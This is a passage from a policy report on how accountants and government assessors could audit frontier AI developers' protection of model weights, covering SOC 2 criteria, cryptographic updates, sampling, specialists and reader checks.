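RAND's study of compliance regimes also deals with who should set and enforce security requirements for frontier developers. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven US regimes and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They describe four approaches and rate the trade-offs:

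| Approach | Who sets the requirements | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under an act of Congress | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | The government, as a condition of buying AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards, disputes and compliance | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
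| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer | Low | Low | None |

RAND doesn't recommend one approach for every situation. Mitch and his coauthors say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI is and whether market incentives are enough to contain the danger. A policymaker who expects catastrophic harm has reason to prefer mandatory standards, while a less worried one may settle for certification or voluntary cooperation. RAND lists protection against foreign states as a goal of the requirements only under mandatory standards.

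A SOC 2 auditor would fit best in the two middle approaches, because both include periodic audits by an outside assessor. Under mandatory standards, RAND envisions inspections and independent penetration tests by the government, so an accountant's report would probably be supporting evidence. The fourth approach could help with drafting the criteria under any of the others. It includes joint work on standards, shared intelligence, and wider developer access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

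Mitch and colleagues rate industry certification only medium-low on compliance because a company that declines it risks little more than its reputation. The example of WebTrust suggests that the risk depends on who else can refuse to deal with the company. The law didn't require certificate authorities to participate in WebTrust either, but browser makers could put an authority out of business. Similarly, cloud providers had more reason to obtain a C5 report once German agencies, and later the health sector, could not use a provider without one.

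Government buyers seem the best candidates to require a clean report from frontier developers, since they are large customers and also bear responsibility for national security. Their requirement would still not cover a developer that sells nothing to the government, or keeps its best model for internal research. Cloud companies could decline to host a model without a clean report, but Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so they would be enforcing the rules against their own investments. Business customers mostly care about their data and might not leave over weak protection of the model.

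The most workable arrangement would resemble WebTrust's. A technical group with expertise like RAND's would choose the measures, government specialists would advise on state attackers, and the AICPA would turn the measures into criteria and publish them for comment. A government buyer or regulator would decide what happens to a developer that fails to meet the criteria. Everything except that last step could start without new legislation or purchasing rules.

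No one appears to have started writing a full set of criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, would be a natural host for an industry consortium. It has published a brief on basic security practices and arranged for members to share information about threats, but does not seem to have released draft criteria for auditors. Three other groups are drafting related material. The SL5 Task Force is covering the top security level, the Cloud Security Alliance is covering catastrophic risks in general, and NIST is writing overlays for AI developers. It would help if they defined terms the same way, since an auditor could otherwise have to work with three different definitions of "copy."

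### When the cryptography changes

Security criteria for model weights need an owner who can change them quickly. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, algorithms that should also resist quantum computers.

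Suppose a weight-security criterion names one algorithm for protecting the keys when a developer sends weights between sites. The developer uses it for every transfer, and the auditor correctly gives a clean opinion. If the algorithm is one of those with a weakness, an attacker with the right method may still be able to read the traffic. The criterion's author could not remove the affected algorithm, because the public does not know which one it is.

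A general requirement for "strong encryption" would avoid naming a fixed algorithm, but it would again be hard to measure, because two auditors could disagree about whether an algorithm was still strong on December 6. The main alternatives are dated versions, emergency amendments and a reference to a list that a government keeps current.

#### Dated versions

Dated versions are the easiest for auditors because the opinion names a version, such as 1.2, and everyone can see what it required. However, new requirements are slow to take effect. IAS Plus' *AICPA Proposed Revision of Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity* records that ASEC's last full revision of the trust services criteria began with an exposure draft in September 2016. The final criteria followed in 2017. The next changes, in 2022, updated the points of focus but not the criteria, according to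 Fitzgerald. The current draft would apply to engagements from the end of 2027, about 14 months after publication. A type 2 report covering all of 2028 would not appear until 2029.

WebTrust was also slow, even after the DigiNotar attack. Browser makers and certificate authorities adopted network security rules in August 2012, a year after the attack, and the corresponding audit criteria applied only to periods starting from July 2014. The jump in AI models' results on AISI's simulated networks took only eight months. Annual updates to the criteria would suit a rule on two-person approval, which changes little, but would be too slow for encryption.

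#### Emergency amendments

An emergency amendment could take effect within days. The owner would publish a notice, give developers a deadline and ask for public comment afterwards. The notice should list the algorithms that remain acceptable, because attackers could learn where to look from a list of withdrawn ones. The amendment should lapse after perhaps six months unless the owner confirms it following the comments. Otherwise the owner could avoid consultation by calling every change an emergency.

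The auditor needs to know how to treat a mid-period change to the criteria. If the owner issues an amendment on June 1 with 30 days to comply, the auditor would test the old rule through June and the new one from July 1. A developer that finished the switch on July 20 would have a 19-day exception. Without a deadline in the notice, one auditor might report a failure starting June 1 and another might report none.

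Only someone who knows about the weakness can write the notice. According to The Record, the US briefed Britain's cyber agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid. RAND or the AICPA might have had to wait for the public statement. Developers can evidently also learn of a weakness before any government does, so the owner of the criteria needs confidential contacts with both developers and governments.

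#### A live government list

Referring to a government list leaves the judgment to specialists. The criterion could require whatever algorithms NIST approves on the day of use, so whoever maintains the weight criteria would not have to amend the text whenever the list changed. The criterion would need to cite the list by its exact title and give the developer time to respond to changes. Auditors would also need a record of what the list contained on each date, because they cannot establish what it required in March by checking a web page in December.

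Government lists can also be out of date. NIST's draft timetable of November 2024 would have allowed the older public-key algorithms until 2035, with some of the weaker versions deprecated after 2030. A company using a weak algorithm could still have met a criterion tied to that timetable on the day of the December announcement. Governments may also have reasons to keep a poor method on the list. Researchers warned in 2007 that a random number generator in a NIST standard could contain a back door. NIST did not advise against using it until 2013, after press reports about the National Security Agency's role.

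A combination seems best. The criteria would rely on the government list for ordinary changes and let the owner be stricter in an emergency:

> The developer uses only algorithms on the named government list to encrypt covered weights and protect the encryption keys. When the list or an emergency notice withdraws an algorithm, the developer replaces it within 30 days and keeps a record of every earlier transfer that relied on it.

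The record matters because replacing the algorithm doesn't protect old traffic. A government may have stored an encrypted transfer hoping to read it later, and the developer can't retrieve that copy. With a record, the developer at least knows which models could be exposed. In a year without an emergency, an auditor could still test the 30-day rule by having the developer replace an algorithm on a test system and timing the work.

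The owner also has to keep references to SOC 2 current. The proposed revision would move the access criteria from CC6 to CC5, so a weight requirement that cites CC6.7 would point to the wrong place. Fitzgerald notes that the AICPA has published no official table linking the old numbers to the new ones. Weight criteria should therefore state their requirements in full and use the AICPA's numbers only as a guide.

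The criteria's owner may also lose funding or interest. To keep abandoned criteria from remaining in reports for years, they should expire after, say, 18 months unless someone renews them. The developer and its auditor would then have to find a newer set or justify the old one themselves.

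## Carrying out the examination and judging the report

Suppose a frontier developer wants a type 2 report covering a full year, and its accounting firm considers the developer's model-weight security criteria suitable. The firm must then decide whether it can take the work and, if so, gather enough evidence for an opinion without giving thieves a new way to reach the weights.

### Accepting the engagement

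An accounting firm must be independent of the company it examines, which could exclude some of the largest firms. PwC, for example, agreed in 2024 to resell ChatGPT Enterprise. A firm with such a deal would have to determine whether the ethics rules allow it to examine OpenAI. The AICPA clarified its independence requirements for attestation work, effective June 15, 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*.

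The firm also has to be competent in the subject. The international standard ISAE 3000 makes suitable skills and knowledge a condition of taking the work, according to ciferi's *What is a practitioner in assurance?* US auditors work under similar rules, since AT-C sections 105 and 205 are based on ISAE 3000, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued*. A firm that has examined hundreds of cloud providers may have nobody who can judge whether a chip isolates a model. It can still accept the work if it can hire such a person and understand their answers.

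Before the examination period starts, the firm should check that the evidence will still exist when needed. If the storage servers keep their logs for only 90 days, an auditor who arrives in December can't establish who read the weights in March.

### What an accountant can test alone

Most of the work needs no knowledge of machine learning. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, conclude that ordinary skills in auditing IT and security transfer well to the systems around a model, including those that protect its weights. They were writing about a company's own auditors, but an outside accountant uses the same skills. The division of work might look like this:

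| Subject | What an accountant can test alone | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Match each reading of the weights to its approvals | Look for ways to read the weights without going through the approval system |
| Configurations | Compare access lists and settings with the criteria, and inspect the record of changes | Find out whether the settings hold up under attack |
| Logs | Check that the logs cover the whole period, and trace alerts to the staff's response | Find out whether an intruder could edit or disable the logs |
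| Limit on outbound data | Compare the device's counters with network bills | Try to send data around the device |
| Hardware isolation | Check that the installed chips are on the approved list | Check that the chips keep the weights encrypted outside their protected area |
| Adversarial testing | Check the attack team's contract, hours, findings and repair dates | Judge whether the attacks were realistic and which routes the team missed |

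An accountant can usually establish that a control was running. It takes a specialist to find out whether someone could get around it.

Testing confidential computing, for example, can require a hardware specialist. Before a server receives the key to the weights, its chip signs a statement of what code the server is running, and the key system releases the key only if that code is approved. An accountant can check that a server with unapproved code doesn't get the key, but the system would pass this test even if an attacker could forge the chip's statement. In 2025, academic researchers extracted the keys used to sign such statements from current processors, using inexpensive equipment that plugs into a server's memory. This attack requires opening the server, and an accountant without a hardware specialist would probably not think to ask who can do that.

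### Who answers for the specialist

The accounting firm signs the opinion and is responsible for all of it. ciferi explains that under ISAE 3000, the accountant cannot delegate responsibility for the conclusion, even when relying on an expert. The model for audits of US public companies is stricter. Amendments to the audit rules, published by the SEC, take a supervisory approach to specialists the auditor employs or engages.

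The partner who signs has to question the specialist's work. Suppose the specialist tests one type of server and finds its isolation sound, but the developer's register of weights lists three types of server. Even a partner who doesn't understand the chip can notice that nobody has tested the other two.

The firm needs to check the specialist's independence separately. The AICPA's ethics code does not count an outside specialist as part of the "attest engagement team," so the firm can't assume that the rules for team members cover the specialist. A 2026 proposal reposted by caalley would make this exclusion clearer. The check matters because many people who know how frontier developers protect their weights have worked for one and may still own shares in it.

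The developer hires the red team that the criteria require, so the team is separate from the auditor's specialist. The specialist can review the red team's plan and repeat a few of its attacks, but should not also be a member of the team. To keep readers from thinking the audit firm is sharing responsibility, US standards generally keep any mention of the specialist out of a clean opinion, so readers who want to know who tested the hardware will have to ask.

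### How many approvals to check

Suppose a company's staff make 10,000 requests a year to open sensitive files. Each request needs an approval, but 500 of them (5%) go through without one. An auditor who checks 25 requests at random has about a 28% chance (0.95 to the power of 25) of picking only approved requests and finding no exceptions. Checking 60 requests lowers that chance to about 5%.

In general, a sample of *n* requests misses a failure rate of *p* with a probability of about (1 − *p*)^*n*. Rarer failures are much harder to find:

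| Requests without approval, out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 25 misses them all | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 28% | 5% | About 60 |
| 100 (1%) | 78% | 55% | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 98% | 94% | About 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | Over 99% | Over 99% | 9,500 |

Auditors choose a sample size partly by setting a tolerable rate, the highest failure rate at which they would still rely on the control. If they find no exceptions in 60 requests, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%.

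That may be good enough for customer records. Many missing approvals are lapses in paperwork, and a support agent who opens a record without approval usually sees one customer's details. The damage therefore grows roughly in line with the number of failures. (An agent who could export the whole database would be a different matter.)

One unapproved session may be enough to copy the entire model, so most of the possible damage comes from the first failure. If the 10,000 requests were all for reading weights, a tolerable rate of 5% would mean accepting up to 500 opportunities to steal the model. The tolerable number is zero. An ordinary sample can't show that there were no unapproved sessions, so testing the two-person criterion requires the full computer match of sessions to approvals.

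Sampling is still useful for questions a computer can't answer, such as whether approvers actually thought about a request. The auditor could read 60 requests and check whether the stated purpose made sense for the person and model involved. A manager who approved 40 requests in two minutes would also deserve attention.

### From exceptions to an opinion

Suppose an approver leaves the company on March 3, but their account stays open until March 12 and someone uses it to approve two requests to read the weights. The auditor would ask who used the account, why nobody closed it and whether other former employees' accounts stayed open. The auditor would also check whether another control limited the damage. If the counters at the edge of the network recorded almost no outgoing data during the resulting sessions, a theft over the network is unlikely. The two sessions still lacked a valid second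 approval, and the report should include them even if the developer fixed the problem the next day.

The effect on the opinion depends on whether the exception is material. Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements* explains that the auditor gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria "in all material respects." An exception is generally material if it could reasonably change a reader's decision. One firm might decide that two sessions out of thousands are immaterial and give a clean opinion, while another might treat any unapproved access to a full copy of the weights as material. The criteria should settle this in advance, for example by treating every such access as material unless the developer can show that no copy left its systems.

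If the problem is material but limited to one part of the criteria, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is clean except for that part. If it is widespread, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, concluding that the controls did not meet the criteria. An auditor who can't get enough evidence either qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. For instance, if the access logs for April and May are missing, the auditor can't conclude that those months had no exceptions just because the examination found none.

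The opinion on weights can differ from the opinion on customer data in the same report. A developer could truthfully advertise a clean opinion on customer data even if the opinion on its weights was adverse, so readers should ask about both.

### The examiners as a way in

An attacker who can't break into a developer's systems may try its accounting firm, because by the end of the examination the firm may hold network diagrams, the names of everyone who can approve access to the weights, and the red team's findings. In 2017, the accounting firm Deloitte confirmed that hackers had broken into its email system, reportedly through an administrator's account protected only by a password.

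Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine this risk for outside evaluators, who test what a model can do. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They list seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
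- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after the work ends

An accountant is less exposed to the first four than an evaluator is, because an examination of controls rarely requires using the model and should never require a copy of it. The last three apply to any outsider with a login.

Hurel and colleagues base their safeguards on established security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for a limited time. In an examination of model-weight security, an auditor could watch an employee search the access logs instead of getting an account on the storage servers. The auditor would record the results needed for the opinion without copying the full logs. If the auditor must have an account, it should expire on the last day of testing, and the auditor should include it when testing old accounts.

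*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) suggests that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices that the company issues. Different auditors can also examine different parts of the company, so that nobody sees everything. The paper proposes backing these measures with nondisclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions. It also notes that companies that share an auditor may worry about their information spreading. A shared auditor would be an especially attractive target for anyone trying to steal weights, because breaking into that one firm could reveal the defenses of several developers.

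A developer could reduce the exposure by having its internal auditors run the most sensitive tests. The AICPA's SOC 2 guide covers using internal auditors' work and repeating their tests, according to its *Subject Index*, so the outside firm could repeat a few of them on site. But Gomez and colleagues point out that in-house auditors raise more doubts about independence.

A developer can also use security as an excuse to withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. If a developer won't let anyone inspect the settings of its outbound data limit, the auditor should not report that the limit worked.

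### The AICPA's warnings about quick SOC 2 reports

A weight examination would rely on SOC 2's reputation, and the accounting profession is worried about that reputation. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software vendors that market SOC 2 reports, some promising results within weeks or even hours. Most of these vendors can't sign an opinion, so some have built networks of accounting firms that can. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a source may be identical apart from the client's logo. A rushed auditor may also rely too heavily on inquiry, which means asking the client whether a control works and accepting the answer.

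O'Brien and the other critics work for firms that compete with these networks, but the AICPA has acted on the same concerns. In May 2026, it issued an alert to peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures for different clients do not meet professional standards. The AICPA also told reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If a reviewer finds signs of trouble, such as an unreasonably short timetable, they may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners.

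The AICPA planned closer monitoring from June 1. Its staff would identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that perform SOC 2 examinations, contact the lead reviewers early and help them select engagements. Under a separate enhanced oversight program, a subject matter expert checks the reviewer's conclusions. A firm that fails its peer review may have to change its quality management system or pay for an outside review of completed work.

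These steps should make it harder to sell a templated examination as an examination of weight security. A firm that checks 25 items for every control and every client, whatever the control protects, is doing what the alert warns against. But peer review would probably work less well for weights than for ordinary SOC 2 reports. A firm may have only one client of this kind, which leaves the reviewer with nothing to compare, and few reviewers could tell whether a test of hardware isolation was adequate. The reviewer would also need to see the auditor's files, so one more outsider would learn how the developer guards its weights. Reading those files on the developer's premises would be safer.

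The vendors' software can connect to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically, which saves a great deal of work in an ordinary examination. On systems that hold weights, however, this connection would give a software company permanent access that an attacker could exploit. RAND's SL3 list rules out third-party access to the weights, so the auditor should collect evidence from those systems another way.

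### Other possible examiners

#### "Frontier AI Auditing"

Brundage and colleagues propose audits with a much wider scope than a weight examination. Their auditors would examine the whole company for four kinds of risk: misuse of its models, unintended behavior by them, failures of information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

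| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to the model and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
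| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Deception through compromised monitoring or hardware, or collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels infeasible in January 2026, and they describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

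A type 2 examination of weight security would be closest to AAL-2, though it would cover only one subject. Both last for months and rely mainly on direct evidence. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. An accountant has to consider fraud, and according to Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's proposed revision of the attestation standards would strengthen the requirements on fraud. But a developer determined to hide a second training cluster probably still could.

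The wider scope helps prevent an error that Brundage and colleagues warn about, in which an auditor is right about one system but wrong about the company. For instance, the auditor might examine a secure public product while the training servers are poorly protected. A SOC 2 auditor makes the same mistake if the system boundary is too narrow. Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. If a developer moves its weights to a new data center the day after the examination period ends, the SOC 2 report remains accurate about the old data center but doesn't cover the new one.

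Some of the paper's many coauthors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to gain from demand for such audits. But the paper also lists accounting firms and penetration testers among the possible providers, and suggests that large professional services firms could work with specialists in AI assessment. A lead auditor would coordinate the work and take responsibility for all of it, much as the signing firm does in a SOC 2 examination.

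#### Government assessors in defense contracting

The US Defense Department uses both private and government assessors. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has three levels for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 has 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171, and the contract determines whether the contractor or an accredited private company does the assessment. At Level 3, government assessors from the Defense Contract Management Agency assess contractors that have already passed a private Level 2 assessment.

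Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to defend against skilled, persistent attackers such as foreign states. Government assessors suit this level because they can draw on secret intelligence and don't depend on the contractor for their fees. The same division could work for model weights, with private examiners handling levels up to SL3 and government assessors handling SL4 and SL5. A developer that had passed the private examination would already have its basic controls in order, so the government's few experts could concentrate on defenses against state attackers.

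CMMC's requirements would not be enough to protect model weights. The 2021 version of NIST SP 800-172 has 35 requirements, including dual authorization for critical or sensitive operations, but the Defense Department left that one out of the 24 it selected for CMMC's top level. A contractor could therefore reach that level without requiring two people to approve copying its model weights. Government assessors, like accountants, would need criteria written for weights.

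### Whether accountants should do it

Accountants have institutions that a new profession of AI auditors would need years to build. They test controls over long periods, keep clients' information confidential and work under independence rules, and a state board can take away their licenses. Security consultants usually know far more about attacks, but no comparable system governs what they must test before telling the public that a company is secure.

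The case against using accountants is that the hardest parts of a weight examination aren't accounting. If specialists test the hardware, judge the red team and explain the results, the accountant who signs the report may add little except a familiar format. The developer also chooses and pays the accounting firm. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor may go easy on a company to keep its business, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. WebTrust is also an imperfect precedent, because its auditors missed serious problems that browser makers later found.

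Accountants seem a reasonable choice up to SL3, where much of the work is checking approvals, access lists and records, as long as the firm brings in good security specialists. At SL4 and above, the assessor mainly has to judge whether a state could defeat the controls, and government assessors are better placed to do that. An accountant's report could still save them work on the routine controls.

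### A reader's checklist

A regulator or customer with a finished report can check the following:

1. Does the auditor give an opinion on the weight criteria by name and version? A mapping table from management is not an opinion.
2. Does the system boundary include the training clusters, backups, unreleased models and any rented servers that hold weights?
3. Is it a type 2 report, what period does it cover, and has the developer moved its weights or changed its main controls since then?
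4. Which security level or class of attacker did the criteria's authors have in mind, and when did they last update the criteria?
5. Which requirements did the developer mark as not applicable, and do its reasons make sense?
6. For each control on access to the weights, did the auditor check every case or only a sample? If it was a sample, how large was it?
7. Did the auditor inspect settings and repeat tests, or mostly ask employees whether the controls worked?
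8. What exceptions did the auditor find, how long did each last, and could anyone have copied the weights in that time? Read these even if the opinion is clean.
9. Did the red team get a dummy file out, how long did it take, and what help did it have?
10. Who tested the hardware, and do those specialists have financial ties to the developer? The firm may have to answer this separately.
11. What were the results of the firm's last peer review, and did it have enough time and staff for this examination?
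12. Does the report describe this developer's systems in particular, or could another company's name replace the developer's without anyone noticing?
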